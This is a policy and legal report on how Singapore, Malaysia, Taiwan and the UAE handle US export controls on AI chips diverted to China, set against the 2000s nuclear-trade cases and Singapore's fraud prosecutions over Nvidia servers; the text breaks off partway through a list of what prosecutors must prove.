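# How transit countries enforce against the diversion of AI chips to China

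## US chip controls and the role of transit countries

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a license from its government before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, arguing that these could help China's armed forces and intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and issues the export licenses.

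Nvidia, the California company that dominates the market for AI chips, relies mostly on factories in Taiwan. Other companies build the chips into servers, which traders and data center operators around the world buy. A buyer can therefore take lawful delivery in a third country and then send the goods on to China. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the one declared or authorized. A transit country is one that goods pass through, or first arrive in, on the way to another. Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have all faced American pressure to stop the diversion of AI chips. They have responded quite differently, partly because their laws differ and partly because the United States had more to withhold from some than from others.

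### Which chips and servers the controls cover

An AI server is a computer that slots into a rack in a data center. It typically holds eight graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, along with ordinary processors, memory and fast network connections. Companies wire thousands of these servers together to train AI models and run them for users. One server can cost several hundred thousand dollars.

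BIS defines the restricted chips by performance rather than brand, under classification 3A090. The upper tier, 3A090.a, includes advanced GPUs for training and running AI models, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that its license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers covers both upper-tier chips and products containing them.

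BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. BIS began to judge those applications case by case, but kept the presumption of refusal for faster chips, such as Nvidia's B300.

US chip controls apply based on who owns the buyer as well as where it is located. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply controlled chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even when the company operates in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which suggests that some exporters doubted it still applied.

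Renting access to chips is different from diverting them. In 2009 BIS took the view that supplying computing power over the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So until November 2026, a Chinese company could use restricted chips in a Malaysian data center without anyone moving them to China.

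### One server, four governments

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan builds a server with eight B300 chips. A trading company in Singapore orders it for a customer in China but names a data center in Malaysia as the end user.

Taiwan's customs service sees the crate first, with a declaration of its contents, buyer and destination. Taiwan requires permits for "strategic high-tech commodities", and officials can hold a shipment that lacks one. But in this case the papers name a plausible buyer in a friendly country. The manufacturer probably knows more than the customs officer, since it has the order history, payment details and serial numbers. American officials may know nothing about the shipment, because the server never passes through an American port and, if the sale needs no US license, nobody has to file an application with BIS.

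Servers sold through Singapore often never physically go there, which limits what its authorities can see. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia had booked 22% of its chip sales to entities with operations in Singapore, while only about 1% had physically arrived for use there (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025). If a company in Singapore pays for a server that is flown directly to Kuala Lumpur, Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect it, though its police can still obtain company and bank records. The figures also cover only Nvidia's own sales, so they may not include servers that another manufacturer builds and sells through Singapore.

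*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes servers that companies exported through Singapore to Malaysia without releasing them into the local market. Singapore can check the declarations on such goods and stop them if it has legal grounds, but it can only ask questions once they have crossed into Malaysia.

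Malaysia has the best chance of catching the hypothetical server because it enters the country, stays for a while and then leaves. Malaysian officials can compare the import record with the equipment in the data center. They can also stop an undeclared export if they know which crate to inspect, but a seller who relabels the server as ordinary computer equipment has a fair chance of getting it through a busy port. Chinese customs officers see the server arrive, but China has no duty to enforce a US ban and may well want the chips.

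No government on this route sees all of it. Singapore's police, for example, could not tell from declarations made in Singapore where the real servers had ended up, so they needed records from the countries at both ends of the journey.

### How far American law reaches

The United States nonetheless asserts authority over the server at every stage. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these regulations cover all US-origin goods wherever they are. They can require a license to export such goods from the United States, to re-export them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them between two parties within the same foreign country.

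A chip made in a Taiwanese factory is not of US origin in the ordinary sense, but BIS applies US export controls to it through the foreign direct product rule, which has two parts.

- **The product.** The item must be a restricted chip, or a computer or component in the related classes. It must also come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant that is itself the product of such technology or software. It is enough if a "major component" of the plant fits that description, which in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an earlier text of the rule, means equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.
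- **The destination.** In that earlier text the rule applied to chips bound for China or Macau. The version in force in August 2026 applied to any location worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

Almost every leading AI chip meets the first condition because advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software. BIS therefore has jurisdiction over the server in the example from the day it leaves the factory in Taiwan.

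An item can be covered by US export regulations without needing a license. Whether it needs one depends on the destination, the user and the use. Before November 2026, a genuine sale of the server to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent would in practice have needed no license, but shipping it on to China would have required one. If the seller in Taiwan knew from the start that the server was going to China, American law would treat the whole trip as an unlicensed shipment to China.

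The United States has much less power to enforce its chip controls abroad than at home. Inside the country, BIS's special agents can make arrests, carry out search warrants, serve subpoenas and seize goods that are about to leave illegally, according to BIS's *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)*. Those powers come from American law and stop at the border, because international law bars a state from exercising police power in another's territory without its consent. Congress has authorized the Commerce Department to investigate and check goods abroad, but under the regulation on such work, BIS officials are to follow the host country's laws "to the extent possible". An American agent who wants to enter a locked warehouse in Kuala Lumpur needs either the owner's permission or a Malaysian officer with the legal authority to enter.

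BIS relies instead on visits, which it calls end-use checks. A pre-license check examines a buyer before the agency decides on an application. A post-shipment verification checks whether delivered goods are where they should be and are being used as declared. The overseas staff for this work is small for a trade worth many billions of dollars. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven positions abroad, including posts in Singapore, Dubai and Taipei. The Singapore office also covers Malaysia and Australia. Agents also fly out from the United States to visit companies, conduct outreach and liaise with local officials, according to BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015).

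If a company refuses an end-use check or misleads the officials conducting it, BIS can add it to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations that suppliers may not send controlled items without a license, which BIS usually refuses. *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that one round of additions included two organizations in Malaysia and one in Singapore, and that BIS's reasons for the round included misleading behavior during end-use checks. Listing can ruin an established business, but it does much less harm to a shell company that its owner set up for a few shipments and can quickly replace.

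### Why local law may not help

The main gap in the system is in local law, which determines whether local police can stop the server if American agents cannot.

Most governments enforce some controls on strategic trade. United Nations Security Council sanctions bind all member states, and Singapore implements them through its United Nations Act 2001, as the law firm Rajah & Tann notes. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act implements lists agreed by groups of countries, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists of conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses.

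The United States set its limits on AI chips unilaterally. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, cited them as an example of unilateral controls and said that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce them. The Ministry of Home Affairs repeated the position on November 12, 2026: "Singapore does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries".

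Balakrishnan told parliament that any of the world's roughly 200 countries may issue its own export rules, and that Singapore cannot enforce them all. He said a small trading state depends on rules that many countries have agreed on, and must give China and the United States the same answer. The government still expects companies to take into account foreign controls that apply to them, and it objects to anyone using Singapore's good name to evade those controls by deception.

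This position is hard to fault legally, but it is also a policy choice. A parliament could add the same chips to its own control list, and Malaysia moved partly in that direction in 2025 when it introduced a permit requirement for exports of American AI chips.

A shipment can therefore break American law without breaking local law. To act on the imaginary server, a prosecutor in Singapore has to find another offense in the same events. The most likely one is a false statement, because the trading company told the manufacturer or customs that the server was for Malaysia. If everyone had told the truth about China, there would be no basis for a fraud charge. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) that the authorities investigate and take enforcement action only on breaches of Singapore's own laws.

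### The tools a transit government has

Fraud law, the basis of Singapore's charges over Nvidia servers, applies even when the chips are on no local control list, because the offense is the deception rather than the export. The offenses in Singapore carry up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors have to prove what the accused knew and said, often with documents held in another country, and the servers are usually gone by then.

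A permit requirement makes prosecution simpler because exporting without the permit is itself an offense, so prosecutors don't need to show that a supplier was deceived. Singapore requires permits for the export, transit and transshipment of goods on its strategic list, and it punishes unlicensed brokering and false declarations, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*. Some countries add a catch-all control, which requires a permit even for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use or user. Because suspicion is enough to trigger the requirement, it is harder for a careless trader to plead ignorance.

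Only seizure keeps the chips out of China. To seize a shipment, customs officers need legal grounds, usually a missing permit or a false declaration, and they need to know which of many thousands of crates to open. A government can also keep its own list of restricted foreign companies, as Taiwan does, so that any export to a listed company draws scrutiny. Like the American list, it can be evaded by naming an unknown company as the buyer on the invoice.

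Enforcement depends on information, much of which is held abroad. American agencies may have intelligence on a buyer, and the manufacturer has the serial numbers. Singapore Customs works with its American counterparts as far as Singapore's law permits. Cooperation can also fail on the American side. In November 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that its police had asked the US authorities several times for help with Supermicro, an American server supplier, and had received little.

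Finally, a transit government can let American inspectors check companies in its territory, or send its own officers with them. BIS carried out such a check at a company in Singapore in June 2025, and the ministry stressed that it was voluntary.

### Unequal leverage before November 2026

Washington's leverage over a transit government depended a good deal on whether chips bound for that country needed a US license. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations, which made the written rules misleading. In practice BIS required licenses only for certain groups of countries and for buyers with a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

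The UAE was in one of those groups, D:4, which BIS uses for concerns about missile technology, while Singapore and Malaysia were in none of them. On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of D:4 but kept the license requirement for most buyers there. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the exceptions.

| Buyer of upper-tier chips | Before July 10, 2026 | July 10 to November 18, 2026 |
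|---|---|---|
| UAE government and approved companies in the UAE | License needed | No license needed |
| Other buyers in the UAE | License needed | License needed |
| Buyers in Singapore or Malaysia with a Chinese parent | License needed | License needed |
| Most other buyers in Singapore or Malaysia | No license needed in practice | No license needed in practice |

BIS reviewed a license application before chips could be shipped to the UAE. It could refuse or delay the application, inspect the buyer first or attach conditions, and American negotiators could insist on a government assurance, a formal promise about how the UAE would protect and use the chips. Most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia needed no license. BIS could still visit them after shipment, since post-shipment verifications also cover goods that need no license, and it could put a company on the Entity List. Beyond that,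 American officials had to rely on persuasion and the threat of a new rule. They carried out that threat in November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the license requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

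## US pressure on Dubai and Malaysia over nuclear parts and Iran trade

The UAE and Malaysia faced similar US pressure in the 2000s, when American officials pressed them to stop traders from using their ports to supply nuclear programs in countries such as Libya and Iran. Neither country had a general law on exports of weapons-related goods when the pressure began. Both had passed one by 2010, though putting the laws into practice took longer.

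### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory

In October 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held about 25,000 aluminum parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The wooden boxes carried the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a small Malaysian company (Taipei Times, 2008).

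The network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist, was behind the order. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) describes "one stop shopping" for countries that wanted nuclear weapons, in which Khan and his associates provided Iran and Libya with centrifuge parts and designs and also gave Libya designs for a weapon.

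Malaysia's police described the order in a February 2004 report, available from Iran Watch as *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, approached SCOPE in 2001 with what looked like a job for the oil and gas industry. He placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, in the factory as a consultant. SCOPE bought 300 tons of aluminum from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, machined it into 14 types of part and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit. Tinner collected the drawings for each part once it was finished, and reportedly took his computer's hard disk when he left in October 2003.

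SCOPE's shipping papers listed only Dubai as the destination. Tahir arranged the last leg to Libya himself, so Malaysian officials could have read every document and found nothing wrong. They would have had no grounds to act anyway. The police report concluded that SCOPE had broken no law, because Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such parts and the aluminum was not on any control list. Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the seized parts could not be certain that they belonged to a centrifuge.

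The police also concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. That may be true, but the investigation was delicate because Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company. The police stressed that the cargo contained no rotors, the spinning parts a centrifuge needs to work. Stephanie Lieggi, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote in 2010 that a different Malaysian company had supplied rotors to the network.

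### Detention in Malaysia, trials elsewhere

The investigation began on November 10, 2003, when officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 met the head of the Malaysian police's intelligence branch and asked for help. Malaysia arrested Tahir the following May under its Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial. A deputy minister said Tahir's presence exposed the country to possible attacks and economic sanctions, according to VOA's *Malaysia Arrests Suspected Senior Figure in Nuclear Network* (2004). Malaysiakini's *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions* reports that the home minister made a similar case to parliament. Malaysia released Tahir in June 2008 without trying him.

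In April 2004 the UAE's central bank governor announced that the authorities had shut down Tahir's Dubai computer company, SMB, frozen its accounts and formed a committee to investigate it, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

The convictions came in other countries, and they were mostly light.

- **Switzerland.** In 2012 a court gave Urs Tinner 50 months and his brother Marco 41, and both walked free because they had already served the time. Their father received a suspended sentence. The United States had lobbied Switzerland not to indict the three and to destroy sensitive evidence, according to the German broadcaster DW.
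- **Germany.** Gotthard Lerch, an engineer, was convicted of minor charges in 2008 and released. Time magazine reported that Malaysia had refused to let Tahir travel to testify against him, and that prosecutors dropped more serious charges partly because American and British intelligence were reluctant to share what they knew.
- **South Africa.** Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer, received a suspended 13-year sentence after a plea bargain, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*.

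Singapore's 2026 complaint that Washington had not answered its requests therefore has a precedent. Prosecutors in the Khan network cases lacked evidence because the governments that wanted the network closed also had secrets to protect.

In January 2009 the State Department announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies, including Tahir but not SCOPE. In the same statement, the department thanked Malaysia and the UAE, among others, for working closely with the United States to shut the network down. Washington lifted its sanctions on Tahir in December 2019, according to Visual Compliance's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions* (2019).

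The case also changed the law for other countries. On April 28, 2004, about two months after the Malaysian police explained why SCOPE had broken no rule, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to set up domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including controls on related materials. Governments could no longer justify inaction by saying that their laws did not cover the goods.

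### Mayrow and the threat to list whole countries

Dubai's trade with Iran was a larger problem for Washington than the Khan network, because most of it was legal and both sides depended on it. *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (Dunne 2012) says that smugglers were drawn to Dubai by the same things that attracted honest traders: a huge port at Jebel Ali, free zones where foreigners could easily set up a company, and long-standing trade ties with Iran. Iran took 17% of the UAE's re-exports in 2010. The United States had been slow to object. The Wisconsin Project's *Nukes ‘R’ Us*, written after the Khan network came to light, argued that Washington had done little to press a country that hosted American troops.

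That changed when the goods began to be used in bombs that killed American soldiers. In June 2006, BIS's *General Order Concerning Mayrow General Trading and Related Entities* (2006) required a license for anything subject to US export regulations, however ordinary, that was going to Mayrow, a Dubai company, or seven related parties. BIS believed Mayrow had acquired electronic parts suitable for roadside bombs. All eight parties shared one address, a flat in Dubai's Bin Yas Center.

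BIS widened the order in September 2006 and again in June 2007, according to its *Amendment to General Order No. 3* (2007). A later US indictment accused two Mayrow managers of forwarding American components to Iran until November 2006, five months after the order took effect, according to the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*. If the allegation is true, listing Mayrow did not immediately stop the trade.

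In February 2007 BIS proposed a new category of countries, "Destinations of Diversion Concern", and asked for comments on it in *Country Group C* (2007). A country might qualify if it handled a large volume of transit trade, had inadequate export controls, had shown that it could not control diversion, and would not or could not help the United States intercept shipments. Another criterion was that the government had no direct part in the diversion, so the category was meant for lax governments rather than complicit ones. Exporters to a listed country could expect to need more licenses, wait longer for them and receive fewer.

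The notice named no country, but readers knew it was aimed at the UAE. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns for stricter export controls, endorsed the idea in *Comments on the U.S. Commerce Department’s Proposed Country Group C* and cited the UAE as its example.

### The UAE's law of 2007

Six months later the UAE had an export control law, Federal Law No. 13 of 2007. It let the authorities ban or restrict the import, export or re-export of any commodity on grounds ranging from public health to national security and foreign policy, according to Zawya's *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007). Export Law Blog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws* reported that Iran's most widely read newspaper had warned that the UAE could not repeat its boom years if it risked its trade with Iran.

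The timing suggests that the law was a response to the BIS proposal, and Dunne judged that American pressure was the most important driver until 2007. But he also found the UAE's decision-making opaque, and Security Council resolutions on Iran had added to the pressure since 2006.

The law had little effect at first. The committee meant to run the system first met in May 2009, 21 months after the law was issued. When Dunne wrote in March 2012, the UAE had still not formally published its control list of goods that need a permit. Officials could not fully enforce the law without this list, because the offenses consisted of breaking permit rules for the goods on it.

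The UAE still stopped some shipments. The Wisconsin Project records that in 2008 it impounded specialized aluminum tubes from Malaysia, titanium sheets on their way from China to Iran and, acting on American intelligence, aluminum sheets that could be used in ballistic missiles. In July 2009 it seized a North Korean military shipment bound for Iran. In March 2008 Dubai's attorney general also sent a man to court for trying to export zirconium, a metal with nuclear uses, and called the case one of the very few of its kind, "if not the first ever". Export Law Blog's *Dubai Prosecutes Export Violation; Hell Freezes Over* (2008) suggests it was probably the first.

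In Dunne's account, the UAE went further because it wanted nuclear power. It announced its plans in 2008 and had to convince foreign governments that sensitive equipment for its reactors would not end up in a neighbor's weapons program. It therefore promised to follow the export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common controls for nuclear goods. Dunne dates significant legal and institutional progress from that point.

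### A power that Washington never used

Congress turned the idea of diversion destinations into law in July 2010, in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA). Under the U.S. Code's *Identification of countries of concern*, the director of national intelligence must report which governments are allowing sensitive goods to pass through their territory to Iran. The next section of the act, which FindLaw reproduces in full, sets out what follows:

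1. The President must designate a country if its government allows "substantial diversion" to Iran. The tests closely resemble those of the 2007 proposal.
2. The President reports to Congress with a list of the goods in question.
3. Within 45 days of that report, exporters need a license to send those goods to the country, and the government presumes that it will refuse.
4. The President may put off the license requirement for 12 months at a time if the country is strengthening its controls, intercepting shipments and enforcing UN resolutions on Iran. American officials then help it to do so.

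The delay clause is well designed, because a government could escape the penalty by building an export control system and would get American training to do it. But by February 2025 no president had designated a country. Caves and Lincy (2025), in *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production*, explain that the power is awkward to use because it treats an importer with a long clean record the same as a one-person company that opened last month, and because using it against a large trading partner would badly hurt American exporters. They prefer stricter licensing for buyers that are newly registered, share an address with other companies or have a single owner. Mayrow and its related companies would have met the shared-address test.

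The UAE and Malaysia both passed their export control laws before CISADA took effect, so it was not the reason they passed them. At most, it gave them a reason to enforce those laws.

### Why Malaysia passed the Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia took six years to pass a law implementing UN Resolution 1540, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. In its 2004 report to the UN, it said that its export rules were mainly "based on economic reasons" and that it needed no help carrying out the resolution. Drafting began in 2005, according to *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* by MASSA, a Malaysian business association. *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, from Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, still gives the UN obligation as the reason for the act.

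Lieggi found that traffickers used Malaysian ports more after Dubai tightened its checks. Iranian buyers gave American suppliers false details about the end user, took delivery in Malaysia and sent the goods on to Tehran. From August 2008 the United States charged, convicted or sentenced defendants in at least six cases involving military technology that passed through Malaysia. In February 2009 the US ambassador, James Keith, said publicly that Malaysia lacked the "political will" to make export controls a priority.

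American officials also advised on regulations and licensing through a State Department assistance program and supported the drafting of the bill. Germany and Japan offered training or advice as well.

The bill passed on April 5, 2010, a week before Prime Minister Najib Razak was due in Washington for President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*, thought Najib probably did not want to arrive empty-handed. The government denied any connection, according to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2010). The denial is hard to believe in full. Resolution 1540 explains why Malaysia had a bill to pass, but not why parliament passed it that week after five years of preparation, and Najib wanted better relations with the United States.

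Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act came into force on January 1, 2011, and covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, as the lawyer Adzim Amir Hamzah explains in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. On paper, it closed the gap that SCOPE had exposed. It created the office of Strategic Trade Controller to run a single permit system and set prison terms of at least five years for offenders.

Observers doubted from the start that Malaysia would use it. Lieggi reported that diplomats in the country expected officials to resist blocking a shipment without clear proof that it was meant for a weapon, which is nearly impossible to get. The Project 2049 Institute (2010), an American think tank, pointed to domestic politics. Najib led a Muslim-majority country and a coalition that was losing by-elections, and he had just denied that Malaysia had cut off gasoline sales to Iran, after saying in Washington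 that it had.

Later evidence on enforcement is thin. At an event on export controls, US officials praised Malaysia for bringing skilled technical experts into the permit system, according to the Department of Energy. This matters because in 2004 the country's own specialists could not identify centrifuge parts from photographs. But the US had helped to write the law, and its praise is little evidence of how many permits Malaysia refused or how many traders it took to court.

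### Iranian buyers after the new laws

Iran kept buying through both countries. Some of the trade was in computers and closely resembled today's server smuggling. Between 2008 and 2012, after the UAE had passed its law, the Iranian company Business Machinery World Wide moved American computer equipment to Iran through two Dubai subsidiaries. The companies pleaded guilty in the United States in 2013 to charges involving more than $30 million of components.

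That case is typical of the Wisconsin Project's chronology, which runs to 2017. All the convictions and guilty pleas it lists after 2009 are American. The last UAE cargo seizure it lists was in July 2009, although the UAE central bank revoked a money exchange's license in 2013 for breaking money-laundering rules. An American group compiled the list, largely from American records, so it may well miss quieter action in Dubai. Even so, the pattern is odd for a country that was supposed to be building up its own enforcement.

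The UAE issued another law in 2021, *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*. In 2024, the United States added 14 non-Iranian organizations to the Entity List for supplying Iran. Five were in the UAE and six were in China and Hong Kong, according to Caves and Lincy, who also name Malaysia and Turkey among the places where small trading companies dissolve after sanctions and reappear under new names. In November 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned 32 people and organizations in several countries, including the UAE, over parts for Iranian missiles and drones, according to the consultancy Alaco.

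This evidence shows that Iranian buyers could still use both countries long after the laws had passed. It does not prove that the laws failed, because American listings depend on where American investigators looked, and nobody can count the shipments that a permit requirement deterred.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

American officials asking Malaysia and the UAE to enforce controls on nuclear goods could point to duties those countries already had. Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged both to control such goods, and separate resolutions restricted trade with Iran. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had also agreed on lists that a government could copy into its own law. Countries have no such duty to control AI chips, and the Security Council is unlikely to create one because China has a veto.

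This difference is smaller than it looks, though. Much of the trade that the United States wanted Dubai to stop was illegal only under American law. The Mayrow order covered any item subject to US export regulations, and Caves and Lincy note that many of the parts in Iranian drones fall below the thresholds of the main US control list. The Malaysian police said in 2004 that local law gave them nothing to enforce, which is much the same position Singapore's ministers take on chips. Malaysia gave up that position on nuclear goods only after the UN had made it untenable, and doing so took six years.

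The Iran and China cases differ more in the transit countries' own interests. The UAE could see some benefit in keeping weapons technology from Iran, which had occupied three islands that the UAE claims and whose nuclear program alarmed it. Singapore and Malaysia have no comparable reason to want China short of computing power, and China can do much more damage to their trade than Iran could have done to Dubai's.

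Chips should be easier to police than centrifuge parts in one respect. A centrifuge casing can pass for an oil-industry part, but an eight-GPU server is hard to mistake for anything else once someone opens the crate. A smuggler can still hide the buyer and the destination, as Tahir did with SCOPE.

The United States got its way in the earlier case when it had something the other country wanted, and this is the part that carries over best to chips. The UAE made real progress when it wanted reactors, and Malaysia acted when its prime minister wanted a warmer welcome in Washington. Chips give American negotiators something similar to offer, and the UAE has since accepted safeguards in return for them. The pressure of the 2000s also left Malaysia with a working permit law, the Strategic Trade Act, which it could use when it decided in 2025 to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

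## Singapore's fraud prosecutions over Nvidia servers

Singapore does not enforce the American limits on AI chips, so when its police began to suspect in early 2025 that local companies were helping to divert servers, they turned to fraud law. By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies over servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus. Their central allegation is that buyers lied to the suppliers about who would use the machines. They have not accused anyone of breaking an American export rule.

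### From the first raids to a fifth defendant

On February 26, 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and took away paper and electronic records. Prosecutors charged three men the next day. The Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) reported that 22 people and companies were under investigation and that customs officers were looking into possible offenses under customs and import and export laws.

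The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025) named the men as Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, both Singaporeans, and Li Ming, a Chinese national. At the time, American officials were asking whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through countries such as Singapore.

At a media conference on March 3, home affairs minister K Shanmugam said the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off that had not come from any government (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and the servers had then gone to Malaysia. The authorities thought they might contain Nvidia chips. Shanmugam did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, and he did not have a figure when a reporter asked how many servers there were.

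He also called the case unrelated to the possible evasion of US export controls. That is a fair description of its legal basis, but Singapore may have had US pressure in mind even if it opened the case on its own initiative. In January, American lawmakers had singled out Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

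Prosecutors told a court on March 13, 2025 that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). On April 2, 2026, they charged a fourth defendant, Jenny Lim, chief financial officer of the Singapore company Aperia International. She allegedly conspired with Wei, the chief executive, and Woon, the head of sales, to defraud Dell's Singapore branch, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

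In July 2026, the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) set out new counts of fraud and money laundering, and the first charges against companies in the case. Police also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$42 million). They allege that Wei paid for it partly with about S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

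Hess (2026) reported on July 7, in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, that Wei had pleaded not guilty. On November 13 prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that allegedly bought servers from Aperia. The accused and the charges announced by that date were as follows.

| Accused | Alleged role | Fraud charges | Other charges |
|---|---|---|---|
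| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia | Conspiring to mislead Dell, Supermicro and Asus | Three counts of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia | Eight counts of conspiring to mislead the same suppliers | One count of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia | Eight counts of conspiring to mislead the same suppliers | One count of money laundering |
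| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | Two counts of misleading Supermicro | Fraudulent trading, and abetting two offenses involving other companies |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | None | 41 counts under the money-laundering law |
| Three Aperia companies | Buyers from the suppliers | Eight counts in total | None |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer from Supermicro | Two counts | None |
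| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Buyers from Aperia | None | Six and 35 counts under the money-laundering law |

None of them had been convicted by mid-November 2026, more than 20 months after the first charges. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

### The 917 servers and 41 charges

The Singapore Police Force announced the latest charges in *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). According to AsiaOne's report of the police statement, Superphi and NJ Global allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and Shi Bingzhe faces 41 charges. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the transactions to between May 2024 and February 2025 and lists six counts for Superphi and 35 for NJ Global. These add up to 41, the number of transactions,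 so there appears to be one charge for each purchase.

Shi is charged with consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). AsiaOne at one point describes the charges as consenting to fraud, but the penalties support CNA's version, since each count carries up to 10 years in prison and fraud carries up to 20. Prosecutors have not accused Shi of lying to Dell or any other supplier.

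The value of the 917 servers is less certain. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026), an article for the identity-checking company Sumsub, puts it at more than US$100 million. That is at least about US$110,000 per server, while a top AI server costs several hundred thousand, so either the total is much higher or many of the servers were cheaper models.

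The US$390 million figure that prosecutors gave in March 2025 covered the whole case as it stood then, more than a year before police named Asus as a third supplier. The count of 917 servers includes only those that Aperia allegedly sold to Shi's two companies, so the whole case may involve more.

### What prosecutors must prove

The fraud charges rest on section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers fraud connected with contracts for goods or services. The section took effect on July 28, 2023 (Rajah & Tann, 2023), about four months before the first alleged lies. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code*, the section, unlike the older offense of cheating, does not require proof that a victim fell for the deception, but it excludes genuine business mistakes and contract disputes.

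Against the Aperia executives, the argument has four steps:

1. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they told a supplier that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers.
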